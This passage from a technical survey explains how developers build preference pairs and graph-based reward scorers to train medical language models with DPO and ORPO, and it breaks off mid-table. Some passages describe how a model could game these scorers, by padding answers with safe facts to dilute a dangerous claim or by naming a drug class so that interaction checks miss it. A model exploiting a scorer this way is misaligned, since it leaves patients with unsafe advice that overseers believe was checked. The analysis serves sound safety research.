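Suppose a disease has 12 true treatments and the graph lists 9 of them. The graph also contains 51 drugs with no link to the disease, including the 3 missing treatments. If a program picks one of these unlinked drugs at random as the wrong answer, the chance that it picks a true treatment is the number of missing treatments divided by the number of unlinked drugs, which is 3/51, or about 6%.

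To get harder wrong answers, the developer might restrict the pool to the 15 unlinked drugs most similar to the known treatments. Treatments for one disease tend to resemble each other, so the smaller pool is likely to include those missing from the graph. The last column below is for a set of 10,000 pairs in which every disease is like this one.

| Pool for the wrong answer | Missing treatments in the pool | Chance of a mislabelled pair | Mislabelled pairs in 10,000 |
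| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 51 unlinked drugs | 3 | 5.9% | about 590 |
| 15 most similar drugs | 2 | 13.3% | about 1,330 |
| 15 most similar drugs | 3 | 20% | 2,000 |

In each mislabelled pair, both answers name a real treatment, and training pushes the model away from one of them.

Harder wrong answers are probably more useful for training, because a model learns little from rejecting an answer it already gives a low probability. But they are also more likely to be correct answers mislabelled as wrong, and the graph cannot be used to identify these. Choosing wrong answers that are moderately similar to the right one would only reduce one problem by worsening the other.

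Two other options look better. A clinician could read the 15 similar drugs once and remove the 3 true treatments, leaving 12 hard wrong answers for every later pair about that disease. For 200 diseases this would take 3,000 short judgements. Alternatively, the program could use only wrong answers that a recorded edge contradicts, as in the spironolactone pair. Missing edges would then not introduce errors into the rejected answers. However, the method would cover only diseases with recorded contraindications, and many of PrimeKG's contraindications seem to be actually warnings.

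A contraindication missing from the graph can still make a chosen answer wrong. If the chosen answer recommends a different drug, the program relies on the graph to list every reason that drug might be unsafe for the patient.

### Turning triples into prose

The graph's triples have to be turned into ordinary sentences like those patients write. Fixed templates, like those used for ClinicalGPT's training questions, control the wording but sound repetitive. A language model produces more natural sentences.

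Wang and colleagues describe two Chinese medical models whose developers used ChatGPT to turn medical knowledge into training examples. BenTsao's developers gave ChatGPT facts from a graph and had it write both the instruction and the answer. For DISC-MedLLM, ChatGPT first matched each piece of disease knowledge with an instruction, then rewrote the two as a patient's question and a doctor's reply. Both sets were for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). A preference pair, however, needs two answers, and any consistent difference in how the language model writes them becomes a clue to which one is chosen.

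Length is the most obvious clue to which answer was chosen. A language model asked for a correct answer may add background, precautions and advice to see a doctor, but when asked for a false one it may stop after the false claim. DPO could then teach the medical model to write longer answers without teaching it any medicine. Similarly, if the chosen answers hedge with "may" and "usually" while the rejected ones are blunt, the trained model may simply become vaguer. A warm tone in only one answer of each pair would be another clue.

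In the spironolactone pair, the chosen answer begins with "No" and both rejected answers begin with "Yes". A model trained on thousands of contraindication pairs like this could learn to advise against every drug. The remedy is to add a reversed pair in which the same woman has a potassium of 4.2 mmol/L and the chosen answer recommends spironolactone. "Yes" and "No" then appear equally often on each side, so the model has to use the potassium result.

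The risk is greater when the two answers come from different sources. *Benchmarking Direct Preference Optimization for Medical Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) includes a method that uses the dataset's reference answer as the chosen answer and has GPT-4o write a rejected answer with deliberate hallucinations. The model being trained could then identify the rejected answer by GPT-4o's writing style, without detecting the false content.

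*Linguistically-Aligned and Visually-Grounded Preference Optimization for Clinically-Augmented Medical Report Generation* (2026) describes a related problem in medical imaging reports. These reports mix clinical findings with differences in wording that have no clinical meaning, and the paper argues that applying DPO directly to them fails to pick out the clinical differences.

The simplest precaution is to write the chosen answer first, then have the same language model change only the sentences that depend on the altered triple. Chen and colleagues also reduce the influence of length during training by averaging over the tokens (pieces of words) in each answer instead of summing over them.

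### Pairs that differ only in their reasoning

In *Mind the Rarities*, a study of rare skin diseases, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) took unusual care over such clues. They made 10,308 pairs from 5,583 published cases and used them to train models that process both images and text. The pairs come from case reports, not a graph, but the same method of construction would suit answers based on paths.

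Each chosen answer is a five-step diagnostic argument that a language model assembled from the case report. Some rejected answers contain three or four reasoning errors, such as settling too early on a first impression, and reach a plausible but wrong diagnosis. The others contain three or four subtler errors but still reach the correct diagnosis, so the model being trained cannot rely on the diagnosis alone to tell chosen answers from rejected ones.

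The instructions for both kinds specified a length within 10% of the chosen answer and the same headings, medical vocabulary and professional tone. Most answers of each kind were between 200 and 2,000 tokens long, with a peak at around 1,000 to 1,200. That overlap is reassuring, but rejected answers could still be slightly longer in every pair without noticeably changing the overall distributions.

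The writing model did not always follow its instructions to keep every fact of the case the same. In one published example, the patient has a pearly growth with rolled borders on her cheek, and a biopsy has confirmed basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. The rejected answer diagnoses actinic keratosis, a precancerous patch, but it also adds scaling to the skin and changes the biopsy findings. A model could detect those changes by comparing the answer with the case, which is easier than detecting a biased argument.

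The instructions also asked the writing model to end each rejected answer with a list of the errors it had inserted. Developers who reuse the instructions need to remove that list before training, because it marks every rejected answer.

A dermatologist who reviewed 50 cases judged 90% of the reasoning sound, which suggests that roughly one in ten of the chosen answers also had flawed reasoning.

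SFT on the same cases raised diagnostic accuracy by between 53% and 152% relative to the starting models, but DPO then added less than 0.6%. The models may already have learned most of what they could from the chosen answers, since they had just trained on them. Liu and colleagues did not train on unmatched pairs for comparison, so it is unclear whether the matching made any difference.

### Checks on a finished set

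Most of these checks are cheap, and a developer can run them before any training.

1. **Search for support for each rejected answer.** Look up its claims under alternative names, and in at least one source outside the graph. Drop the pair if anything suggests that the claim is true.
2. **Have clinicians read a sample from each method.** Random replacements, sibling swaps, broken paths and graph walks will have different error rates. For each pair, the clinicians should record whether the chosen answer is correct and whether the rejected one is actually wrong.
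3. **Compare the two answers within each pair.** Count how often the chosen answer is longer, more hedged or more negative. Each figure should be close to 50%.
4. **Try to guess the labels from style alone.** Hide the prompts, mask the medical terms and train a simple classifier to identify the chosen answers. On 1,000 pairs that it has not seen, a score above about 53% means that the writing is giving the labels away.
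5. **Check that entities appear on both sides.** If spironolactone occurs only in rejected recommendations, the model may learn to avoid the drug altogether.
6. **Measure how hard the pairs are.** Calculate the probability that the untrained model gives to each answer. If it already favours the chosen answer in nearly every pair, the wrong answers are too easy.
7. **Split the data by fact.** Put every pair that uses a given triple either in the training set or in the test set. Otherwise a good test score may only mean that the model has memorised the triple.
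8. **Record where each pair came from.** Store the triples, the graph's version and the method with the pair, so that developers can withdraw it if a clinician later finds that an edge is wrong.

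## Ranking a model's own answers with the graph

Developers can have the model answer each question several times, score the answers with the graph, and pair a high-scoring answer with a low-scoring one, instead of writing both answers in advance. Jiang and colleagues did this in 2024 with a score that counted matching triples. Newer scorers also measure how strongly the graph connects the entities in an answer, or how dangerous the answer's advice is. Pairs are called on-policy when their answers come from the model in its current state.

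When a pair is made from the model's own answers, the rejected answer contains a mistake the model actually made, whereas an altered triple may describe a mistake it would never make. But the labels are less certain, because free-text answers have to be matched to facts in the graph, and an error in matching can lead to the worse answer being labelled as preferred. Pairs written by a program from triples don't need this step, since each sentence comes from a known triple.

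### From several answers to one pair

Abdullah, Cambria and Živković (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Alignment for Physiologically-Safe Clinical Language Models*, give the fullest example. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,750 invented clinical scenarios about hazards such as drug interactions and contraindications. Each round of training has five steps:

1. The model writes eight answers to each question.
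2. A program finds the medical terms in each answer and matches them to UMLS concepts, a process known as entity linking. It drops terms that it can't match confidently, along with terms that the answer negates.
3. A scorer built on the graph gives each answer a number between 0 and 1.
4. The program keeps two of the eight answers, marking the higher scorer as chosen and the lower scorer as rejected.
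5. The model trains on the 1,750 pairs with ORPO, and the updated model writes the answers for the next round.

Five rounds require 70,000 answers. Scoring them takes only 0.4 GPU-hours per round (hours of work by one graphics processor), compared with 1.8 for writing them. The whole process takes about four times as much compute as a single round of ORPO. The graph is needed only during training.

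### Walking from symptoms to a disease

RLKGF, from Yan and colleagues, scores simpler answers, each naming one disease from a list. A program finds the patient's symptoms in the graph. It then collects every disease linked to them, and the other symptoms of those diseases, into a small graph for that patient.

Most of the score comes from a random walk with restart. The walk starts at one symptom and follows a randomly chosen link at each step, sometimes jumping back to the start. The more time it spends at a disease, the more strongly the graph connects that disease to the symptom.

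Suppose that fever links to gastroenteritis and influenza, but diarrhoea links only to gastroenteritis. After one step, ignoring restarts, the chances of landing on each disease are:

| Starting symptom | Gastroenteritis | Influenza |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fever | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Diarrhoea | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Diarrhoea has more influence on the result than throat discomfort because it links to only one disease. In one patient's graph from Yan and colleagues, throat discomfort links to at least eight diseases, including pneumonia, dermatitis and coronary heart disease, so a step from it has at most a one-in-eight chance of reaching any one of them. The walk therefore gives less weight to vague symptoms without anyone having to label them.

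The full calculation repeats the update *w′* = *cÃw* + (1 − *c*)*e* until the numbers settle. Here *w* lists the probability of being at each entity, *Ã* holds the chances of moving between linked entities, and *e* puts all the probability on the starting symptom. The counter moves on with probability *c* and returns to the start with probability 1 − *c*. (The paper calls *c* the restart probability, but in the formula it is the chance of moving on.)

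With *c* = 0.7, the value Yan and colleagues used, the averages in this example settle at about 0.29 for gastroenteritis and 0.12 for influenza, and the remaining probability stays on the symptoms. The split between the two diseases is now 72 to 28 instead of 75 to 25, because a longer walk can go from diarrhoea to gastroenteritis, back to fever and on to influenza.

RLKGF also uses a graph neural network, which represents each entity as a list of numbers and mixes in its neighbours' numbers. After two rounds of mixing, entities with similar surroundings tend to have similar lists. The program compares each symptom's list with each disease's list to get a similarity score.

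The method converts the walk scores and the similarity scores into shares across the candidate diseases, then combines them as *R* = *μR*ₛ + (1 − *μ*)*R*ₚ, where *R*ₛ is the similarity share and *R*ₚ the walk share. Yan and colleagues got better results from a small fixed *μ*, which gives most of the weight to the walk share, than from a learned *μ*.

RLKGF feeds *R* to PPO. To use the same score for DPO, a developer could sample several answers, identify the disease each one names, and mark the answer with the higher *R* as chosen. In the example, an answer naming gastroenteritis would be chosen over one naming influenza.

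Answers that name the same disease would tie, however different their explanations, and a question would yield no pairs once the model always gave the same diagnosis. Some pairs would also have the wrong label, since the disease with the highest score matched the recorded diagnosis in only 68% to 83% of cases across the four sets of dialogues. Yan and colleagues found that the gaps between scores shrink as the number of candidate diseases grows, so longer lists would produce more near-ties.

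### Multiplying three measures of safety

Advice about treatment rarely comes down to one entity, so Abdullah and colleagues score everything that the linker finds in an answer. Their graph merges UMLS, DrugBank and six other sources into 847,392 nodes (entities) and 3.2 million triples. The score is:

score = *S*_hom × sigmoid(*S*_path) × (1 − *P*_int)

- *S*_hom measures whether the answer respects homeostasis, the body's need to keep quantities such as blood potassium within limits. Each limit has a fixed function, based on clinical reference ranges, that falls gradually as the limit is passed. *S*_hom is the average of these functions.
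- *S*_path measures how plausibly the graph connects the entities in the answer. A graph neural network, trained to predict missing links, rates each step. The scorer multiplies the ratings along every path of up to three triples, adds up the paths between two entities, and averages over all pairs of entities. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + *e*^(−*x*)), then squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1.
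- *P*_int is the severity of the worst interaction between any two drugs in the answer, from 0 for none to 1 for the most severe.

An answer with values of 0.95, 4 and 0.05 scores 0.95 × 0.982 × (1 − 0.05) = 0.886, where 0.982 is the sigmoid of 4. An answer that is nearly as good in other respects but combines two dangerous drugs might have values of 0.90, 4 and 0.90, which give a score of 0.90 × 0.982 × (1 − 0.90) = 0.088.

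An average of the three factors would also rank these two answers correctly. The choice of formula starts to matter when the dangerous answer competes with a mediocre one:

| Answer | *S*_hom | *S*_path | *P*_int | Product | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good advice | 0.95 | 4 | 0.05 | 0.886 | 0.961 |
| Good advice apart from a dangerous drug combination | 0.90 | 4 | 0.90 | 0.088 | 0.661 |
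| Vague, less dangerous advice | 0.50 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.200 | 0.600 |

Averaging the scores ranks the dangerous answer above the vague one, because the dangerous answer's strengths make up for its drug interaction. Multiplying the scores prevents this, since a factor of 0.10 cuts the rest of the answer's score by nine-tenths. Abdullah and colleagues got a safer model from the product than from an average, by their own safety measure.

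The protection is uneven, though, because *P*_int depends on the single worst interaction, while *S*_hom is an average. If the scorer checked 20 limits, an answer that completely violated one and respected the other 19 would still have an *S*_hom of 0.95. Abdullah and colleagues describe this term as the dominant safety gate, yet one lethal effect on potassium would barely lower it. Taking the lowest value instead of the average would fix that, but would also make the score more sensitive to an error in any one function.

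Gaps in the graph can raise or lower the score. If no path connects the answer's entities, *S*_path is 0 and its sigmoid is 0.5, so missing paths can roughly halve a score but can't bring it close to zero. A missing drug interaction is more dangerous, because it removes the penalty. If the graph lacked the interaction in the table's dangerous answer, *P*_int would be 0 and the score would rise from 0.088 to 0.884, almost as high as the score for the good advice. Abdullah and colleagues warn that drug combinations newer than the graph may get falsely permissive scores for this reason.

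### Counting supported claims and valid steps

Other scorers check the reasoning in an answer step by step. Two of them supply rewards for group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that samples a group of answers and compares each answer's reward with the group average. GRPO uses every answer in the group, while DPO and ORPO would need a program to pick two of them to form a preference pair.

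Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Lung-R1*, built a graph of lung disease with about 59,000 nodes and 164,000 edges. Their reward has three parts:

- Half depends on how well the diagnosis matches the reference, on a scale from 0 to 5.
- A quarter is the share of medical claims that the graph supports, with partly supported claims counting as half.
- A quarter is the share of reasoning steps that use a valid relation in the right direction.

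Dividing by the number of claims improves on Jiang and colleagues' count, in which an unsupported statement did not lower the score. However, the reward penalises all unsupported claims equally. Suppose an answer has a perfect diagnosis, ten claims and ten reasoning steps, and one claim is dangerously wrong and makes one step invalid. The answer's reward is 0.50 + 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.95. A trivial error would lower the reward by the same amount. The model could also dilute the dangerous error by adding ten safe textbook facts, which would raise the share of supported claims from 90% to 95%.

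*MedCEG* (Mu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate small graph for each case instead of a general medical one. The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro writes reasoning that reaches the known answer. Three other models extract triples from this reasoning, and a triple stays if at least two of them found it. A program then traces back from the conclusion, keeps the triples that lead to it, and removes shortcuts that skip a step.

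The reasoning part of the MedCEG reward measures how much of this graph the trained model's answer recovers. Node coverage compares the concepts in the answer with those in the graph. Structural correctness is the share of the graph's triples that appear in the answer, and chain completeness is the share that appear in the answer's largest connected group. If the graph has six triples and the answer contains five of them, in separate groups of three and two, structural correctness is 5/6 and chain completeness is 3/6.

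Adding a false triple to that answer would change neither figure, because both measure only what the answer left out. A separate reward does cover the final answer. Language models produced the reference graph, so MedCEG is closer to AI feedback than to a check against curated facts.

*CheXPO-v2* (Liang, An and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to models that interpret chest X-rays. It splits the model's reasoning into triples of disease, relation and anatomy, and penalises those that are inconsistent or invented. This can catch a correct diagnosis that rests on a finding in the wrong part of the chest, which a reward based only on the final answer would miss. *CheXPO-v2* also concentrates training on examples where the model has low confidence. Developers who rank answers could likewise use low confidence to choose which questions to sample many times.

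Any of these rewards could rank answers for DPO, but they would treat errors and omissions differently:

| Scorer | A false claim in the answer | A true claim missing from the graph |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RLKGF | Matters only if it is the diagnosis | Lowers the score of a correct diagnosis that relies on it |
| Neurosymbolic Alignment | Matters if it affects a limit, a path or a drug interaction | Can lower the path term, or remove the penalty for a dangerous drug combination |
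| Lung-R1 | Lowers the share of supported claims | Lowers the share of supported claims |
| MedCEG | Earns nothing and costs nothing | Earns nothing and costs nothing |

Lung-R1's score is the strictest on invented facts, and therefore also on true facts that the graph lacks. If a new drug is missing from the graph, the score treats an answer that correctly recommends it the same as one that makes up a drug. Developers who choose this kind of score need a more complete graph, or a third category for claims that the graph neither supports nor contradicts.

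### When the program links the wrong entity

Each scorer that uses a shared graph depends on matching words to the right entities. For one of their datasets, Yan and colleagues had people align the symptoms and diseases with standard terms, so that "lower back pain" and "lumbar pain" became one entity. Doing this by hand isn't practical for the 14,000 new answers that Abdullah and colleagues score in each round.

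Automatic linking fails in several ways. "ASA" can mean aspirin or a scale anaesthetists use to grade how ill a patient is. "Renal failure" may link to a single node whether the failure is sudden or long-standing, although safe prescribing can depend on the difference. If the linker drops a drug because its match is uncertain, the drug can't trigger an interaction penalty, and a dangerous answer may score well.

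To measure the effect, Abdullah and colleagues introduced linking errors and retrained the model. Their safety measure is the share of answers that score above 0.85 on their own scorer.

| Linking during training | Answers rated safe |
| --- | --- |
| No added errors | 90.8% |
| 5% of terms linked to a sibling concept | 89.2% |
| 10% of terms linked to a sibling concept | 87.1% |
| 20% of terms linked to a sibling concept | 83.5% |
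| 10% negation errors | 86.4% |

A negation error treats a phrase such as "denies metformin use" as if the patient took metformin. At equal error rates, negation errors did more damage than mistaken links to a sibling concept, probably because siblings often have similar properties, while missing "denies" reverses the phrase's meaning.

### Warnings, doses and timing

Even with perfect linking, a list of entities leaves out what the answer says about them. Suppose a patient writes that she takes warfarin, an anticoagulant, and asks what she can take for back pain. Ibuprofen would raise her risk of bleeding. The model writes two answers:

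- Answer A recommends ibuprofen and doesn't mention warfarin.
- Answer B warns her not to combine ibuprofen with warfarin and suggests paracetamol.

In Abdullah and colleagues' published pseudocode, the scorer receives the answer but not the question, so answer A gives it only one drug and *P*_int is 0. Answer B contains both warfarin and ibuprofen. If the program doesn't recognise B's warning as a negation, *P*_int is high, B's score falls sharply, and A, the dangerous answer, becomes the chosen one.

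To prevent this, the program could add the drugs and conditions in the question to the entities it scores. It would also have to record whether the answer recommends each drug, warns against it or only mentions that the patient takes it.

The other scorers have different problems with negation. RLKGF's walk has no term for absent symptoms, although three of its four datasets record them. A doctor may rule out a disease because the patient has no fever, but the walk gives the same score as if nobody had asked about fever. Lung-R1 checks relations as well as entities, so it can in principle distinguish "treats" from "contraindicated in". MedCEG compares concepts by the similarity of their text representations, so it may rate hyperkalaemia and hypokalaemia as close matches even though they are opposites.

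Dose is a problem for all of them because spironolactone is the same node in the graph whether the answer recommends 25 mg or 250 mg. Dosing errors in children and older people make up 15% of the scenarios that Abdullah and colleagues wrote, but their formula has no term for dose. A separate rule would have to compare the amount with a safe range for the patient's age, weight and kidney function.

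A set of entities also leaves out the timing of events. Someone who stops the antidepressant fluoxetine must wait about five weeks before starting phenelzine, an older antidepressant, because the two can interact fatally. An answer that explains the wait gets the same interaction penalty as one that says to start phenelzine tomorrow, because both contain the same two drugs. Abdullah and colleagues acknowledge the general problem and give the example of kidney damage that builds up over a course of antibiotics.

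### Choosing two answers from eight

Once the answers have scores, the program must choose two to keep. Abdullah and colleagues keep one pair per question but don't state how they choose it. Pairing the best and worst of the eight answers is the obvious choice, since the widest gap in scores gives the most reliable label, but those answers may differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell which difference mattered. Two answers with closer scores might isolate one mistake, but they are more likely to be in the wrong order.

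The average score gap in their pairs fell from 0.42 in the first round to 0.22 in the fifth. This is expected as the model stops giving its worst answers, but it also makes random errors in the score matter more. Suppose all eight answers were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 0.08. The highest and lowest scores would still differ by about 0.23 on average. If the program did select the best and worst answers by score, some late pairs may reflect mostly random error. Abdullah and colleagues kept 1,750 pairs in every round, one for each question, so they evidently didn't discard close pairs as Jiang and colleagues had.

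A wide gap isn't enough by itself. If the eight scores run from 0.05 to 0.40, the chosen answer is still poor. This is especially awkward with ORPO, because its fine-tuning part trains the model to reproduce the chosen answer. A program could apply three conditions before accepting a pair:

1. The chosen answer scores above a fixed minimum, such as the 0.85 that Abdullah and colleagues use to count an answer as safe.
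2. The gap is clearly larger than the random error in the scores, which developers can estimate by rewording some answers without changing their meaning and scoring them again.
3. The chosen answer addresses the question. Otherwise a vague reply that names no drugs could win by giving the scorer nothing to penalise.

Questions that fail the first condition round after round are good candidates for a prewritten answer.

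### Prewritten or on-policy pairs

On-policy pairs are useful because a fixed set goes out of date. After some training, the model may no longer write anything like the rejected answers, so it learns little from the pairs, and the mistakes it still makes aren't in the set. Sampling new answers from the current model brings those mistakes in. Both answers also come from the same model, which removes most of the style differences that can reveal which answer is preferred in prewritten pairs.

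Some evidence for this comes from ORPO. When Abdullah and colleagues removed the repeated rounds, the share of answers rated safe fell from 90.8% to 79.3%. But five rounds also supply five times as many pairs and more training, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from fresh answers. They also didn't test prewritten graph-derived pairs. Sampling eight answers per question instead of four added 2.1 percentage points, while sampling sixteen added only 0.5 more.

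On-policy pairs work best on questions that the model gets right some of the time. If it makes a dangerous mistake in 2% of its answers, a set of eight answers has only a 15% chance of including one, and a set of sixteen has a 28% chance. Similarly, if the model is right only 2% of the time, most sets contain no good answer to choose. In both cases, a developer can write the missing answer from the graph.

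Repeated sampling also gives the model more chances to exploit the scorer. Abdullah and colleagues warn that a model may learn to name a class of drugs instead of a specific drug. Recommending "an anti-inflammatory" to the patient on warfarin is no safer than recommending ibuprofen, but the interaction check may miss it. If such answers are preferred in one round, the model writes more of them in the next. A fixed set of pairs can also contain errors, but their number doesn't grow from round to round.

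Prewritten pairs are easier to check, because clinicians can read them before training starts and developers can correct them once. On-policy pairs change in every round, and clinicians can realistically read only a sample.

For most medical projects, a mixture of prewritten and on-policy pairs seems sensible. Prewritten pairs can cover rare, serious hazards for which the graph has a checked edge, such as spironolactone in hyperkalaemia, and on-policy pairs can deal with the more common mistakes. Clinicians should read a few dozen of the on-policy pairs in each round, including some with narrow score gaps and some in which the chosen answer names no specific drug. Developers should stop if the scorer's choices start to look wrong.

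## What direct preference optimisation learns from the pairs

A model in DPO training has no access to the graph. Anything it learns about medicine must come from the differences between the two answers in each pair, and the training loss (the number that training is designed to reduce) determines which of those differences affect what it learns.

### From a reward to a loss

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives the DPO loss from the RLHF objective. In the steps below, *a* is any answer to a given prompt, π(*a*) is its probability under the model in training, and π₀(*a*) is its probability under the reference model. All logarithms are natural.

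1. Suppose every answer has a reward *r*(*a*). RLHF looks for the model with the highest average of *r*(*a*) − β log(π(*a*)/π₀(*a*)) over its own answers. The second term is a penalty for moving away from the reference model, and β sets its strength.
2. The best model under that penalty is π(*a*) = π₀(*a*) exp(*r*(*a*)/β)/*Z*, where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. It multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that grows with the reward.
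3. Rearranging gives the reward in terms of the two models: *r*(*a*) = β log(π(*a*)/π₀(*a*)) + β log *Z*.
4. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, puts the chance that a rater prefers answer *w* to answer *l* at σ(*r*(*w*) − *r*(*l*)), where σ is the sigmoid function.
5. Putting step 3 into step 4 gives σ(*m*), where the margin *m* is β[log(π(*w*)/π₀(*w*)) − log(π(*l*)/π₀(*l*))]. The DPO loss for a pair is −log σ(*m*), with *w* as the chosen answer and *l* as the rejected one.

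*Z* is a sum over every answer the model could write, so nobody can calculate it in practice. But it is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels in step 5.

To see the effect of β in step 2, suppose there are only two possible answers. The reference model gives the better answer a probability of 20%, and that answer's reward is 0.2 higher than the other's. With β at 0.1, the best model gives the better answer a probability of 65%. With β at 0.5, the penalty is stronger and the probability is only 27%.

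### One pair, two outcomes

The probability of a whole answer is tiny, so developers work with its logarithm. In this example, the reference model gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −20 and the rejected answer −18, and β is 0.1. The last two columns show two possible results of training.

| | Reference model | Outcome A | Outcome B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log-probability of the chosen answer | −20 | −19 | −22 |
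| Log-probability of the rejected answer | −18 | −23 | −26 |
| Change in the chosen answer | 0 | +1 | −2 |
| Change in the rejected answer | 0 | −5 | −8 |
| Margin | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Loss | 0.693 | 0.437 | 0.437 |

In outcome A the margin is 0.1 × (1 − (−5)) = 0.6, and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.437. The chosen answer becomes 2.7 times as likely as before. In outcome B the chosen answer's probability falls to about a seventh of its original value. The margin and loss are still the same as in A, because they depend only on the difference between the two answers' changes in log-probability, and the rejected answer's probability falls even further.

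In both outcomes, the chosen answer ends up 55 times as likely as the rejected one. The outcomes differ only because the model can also write other answers. In outcome B, the chosen and rejected answers have both lost probability, so some other answer must have gained it, and the training loss does not determine which.

Rafailov and colleagues also worked out how strongly each pair affects the model. The weight is σ(−*m*), which falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.35 once the margin reaches 0.6, so pairs that the model has already learned have less effect. When they removed this weighting, the model could degenerate. All pairs start with the same weight because the margin measures change from the reference model, so an easy pair, whose rejected answer the model would almost never write anyway, at first gets as much weight as a hard one.

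### Why the chosen answer can lose probability

Outcome B is common and is known as likelihood displacement. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, reproduced it in about the simplest setting possible. They gave small models a statement to agree or disagree with in one word, and trained each model with DPO on a single pair of words.

When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, on average over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the gains went to harmless variants such as lower-case "yes". The dangerous shifts towards words of opposite meaning happened when the chosen and rejected words were similar.

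The mechanism is easier to follow with invented numbers. A language model stores a list of numbers for every word, and a word becomes more likely as the model's internal state moves in the direction of its list. Suppose each list has only two numbers, the first for how negative the word is and the second for how short it is:

- No = (2, 1)
- Never = (3, −1)
- Yes = (−2, 1)

DPO moves the internal state in the direction of the chosen word minus the rejected one, which is (2, 1) − (3, −1) = (−1, 2). Both words are negative, so subtracting one from the other removes most of what they share, and the direction that remains is "shorter and less negative". Multiplying each list by that direction and adding up gives the change in each word's score: 0 for "No", −5 for "Never" and +4 for "Yes". "Yes" gains most although it is in neither answer. (In a real model the lists are much longer, and training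 also adjusts the lists themselves, which helps the chosen word.)

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score called CHES. The score is *C*·*R* − *C*·*C*, where *C* is the sum of the model's internal states as it processes the chosen answer and *R* is the same sum for the rejected answer. They sorted a general preference dataset by this score, took groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking, and trained on each group separately. Chosen answers lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability, as intended, in the lowest-scoring groups.

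Edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict the effect, so a developer can't reliably find the risky pairs by comparing their wording.

In a safety-training experiment, Razin and colleagues had a model answer each unsafe request twice, marked the better refusal as chosen, and trained with DPO. In over 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals. The training was meant to make the model refuse more often, but the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected scores prevented the fall, as did adding an SFT term to the loss, but filtering raised refusals more.

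Later work suggests that the effect doesn't correct itself. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO for four passes over a set of Reddit summaries. Of the chosen summaries that lost probability in the first pass, 99.63% lost more in every later pass. The trained model's own summaries eventually got worse too. GPT-4 preferred them to the original model's 51.8% of the time after one pass, but only 34.7% after four. With the researchers' alternative loss, this rate stayed at about 51%, and only 4.21% of the chosen summaries that lost probability in the first pass kept losing it. After a single pass, the two losses performed about equally well on standard benchmarks.

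*DPO-Shift* (2025) reports the same fall on test data, so it isn't confined to the training pairs. Researchers have proposed several other remedies. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) weakens the push against the rejected answer depending on how probable the two answers currently are. It also reviews earlier methods, including DPO-Positive, which stops the chosen answer from losing probability. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (September 2026) still calls the effect a critical issue and links it to pairs whose answers are similar.

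Razin and colleagues point out that DPO often works well for general instruction-following, so much of the displacement there may be harmless. In medicine, that would depend on which answers gain probability, and a shift to a paraphrase of the correct advice would do no harm.

Graph-derived pairs look vulnerable to this effect because the better ones are similar by design. Changing only one fact to produce the rejected answer removes stylistic clues, but it also leaves the two answers nearly identical. The pairs most like the two refusals are probably those in which both answers reach the right conclusion and only the reasoning differs, or on-policy pairs in which both answers are acceptable. Razin and colleagues did not use medical pairs, so this is an extrapolation, but it is a good reason to measure the effect before training on thousands of such pairs.

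### The fact, the wording or the length

The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each calculated from the prompt and the tokens before it. If both answers open with the same sentence, that sentence adds the same amount to both log-probabilities and cancels out of the margin. Training therefore acts on the places where the answers differ, whatever the difference is.

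In the spironolactone pair, the model can lower the loss by changing only the probabilities of the opening words, "No" and "Yes". If training raises the probability of "No" as the first word from 10% to 90% and lowers that of "Yes" from 90% to 2%, the log-probabilities change by +2.2 and −3.8, which gives a margin of 0.6 at a β of 0.1. The model would then reach the loss in the worked example without learning anything about potassium.

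Length can have a similar effect. If the rejected answer is 50 tokens longer and training lowers the log-probability of each extra token by 0.1, the margin grows by 0.5, again without any change to the medical fact. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists length and style among the shortcuts that models exploit under both DPO and RLHF.

Xiao and colleagues also note that standard DPO compares whole answers, so one mistake in a long chain of reasoning counts against the entire chain. A rejected answer made by breaking one step of a path still contains several true steps. The true steps before the break cancel in the loss if the chosen answer words them identically. The true steps after the break don't cancel exactly because they follow a different sentence in each answer, so training may make them less likely too.

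The loss also has no term for harm. One rejected answer might recommend a slightly less suitable painkiller, and another might recommend starting spironolactone in a patient whose potassium is already dangerously high. Both pairs begin with a loss of 0.693 and a weight of 0.5. If 100 of 10,000 pairs concern potentially fatal errors, those pairs account for 1% of the initial loss.

A developer can correct this by multiplying each pair's loss by a severity weight. A weight of 10 for the fatal errors and 1 for everything else raises the fatal errors' share of the starting loss to about 9%. Some graphs could supply the weights, such as those that grade drug interactions by severity. A mislabelled pair with a weight of 10 does ten times the damage, so clinicians should check the high-weight pairs first.

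### SFT and DPO on clinical tasks

In *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine*, Savage, Ma and colleagues (2025) compared SFT and DPO on several kinds of clinical text. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with SFT, then applied DPO to the best SFT model. Each training set had fewer than 5,000 examples. They scored three of the tasks by F1, which runs from 0 to 1.

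| Task and measure | Llama 3: base, SFT, DPO | Mistral: base, SFT, DPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
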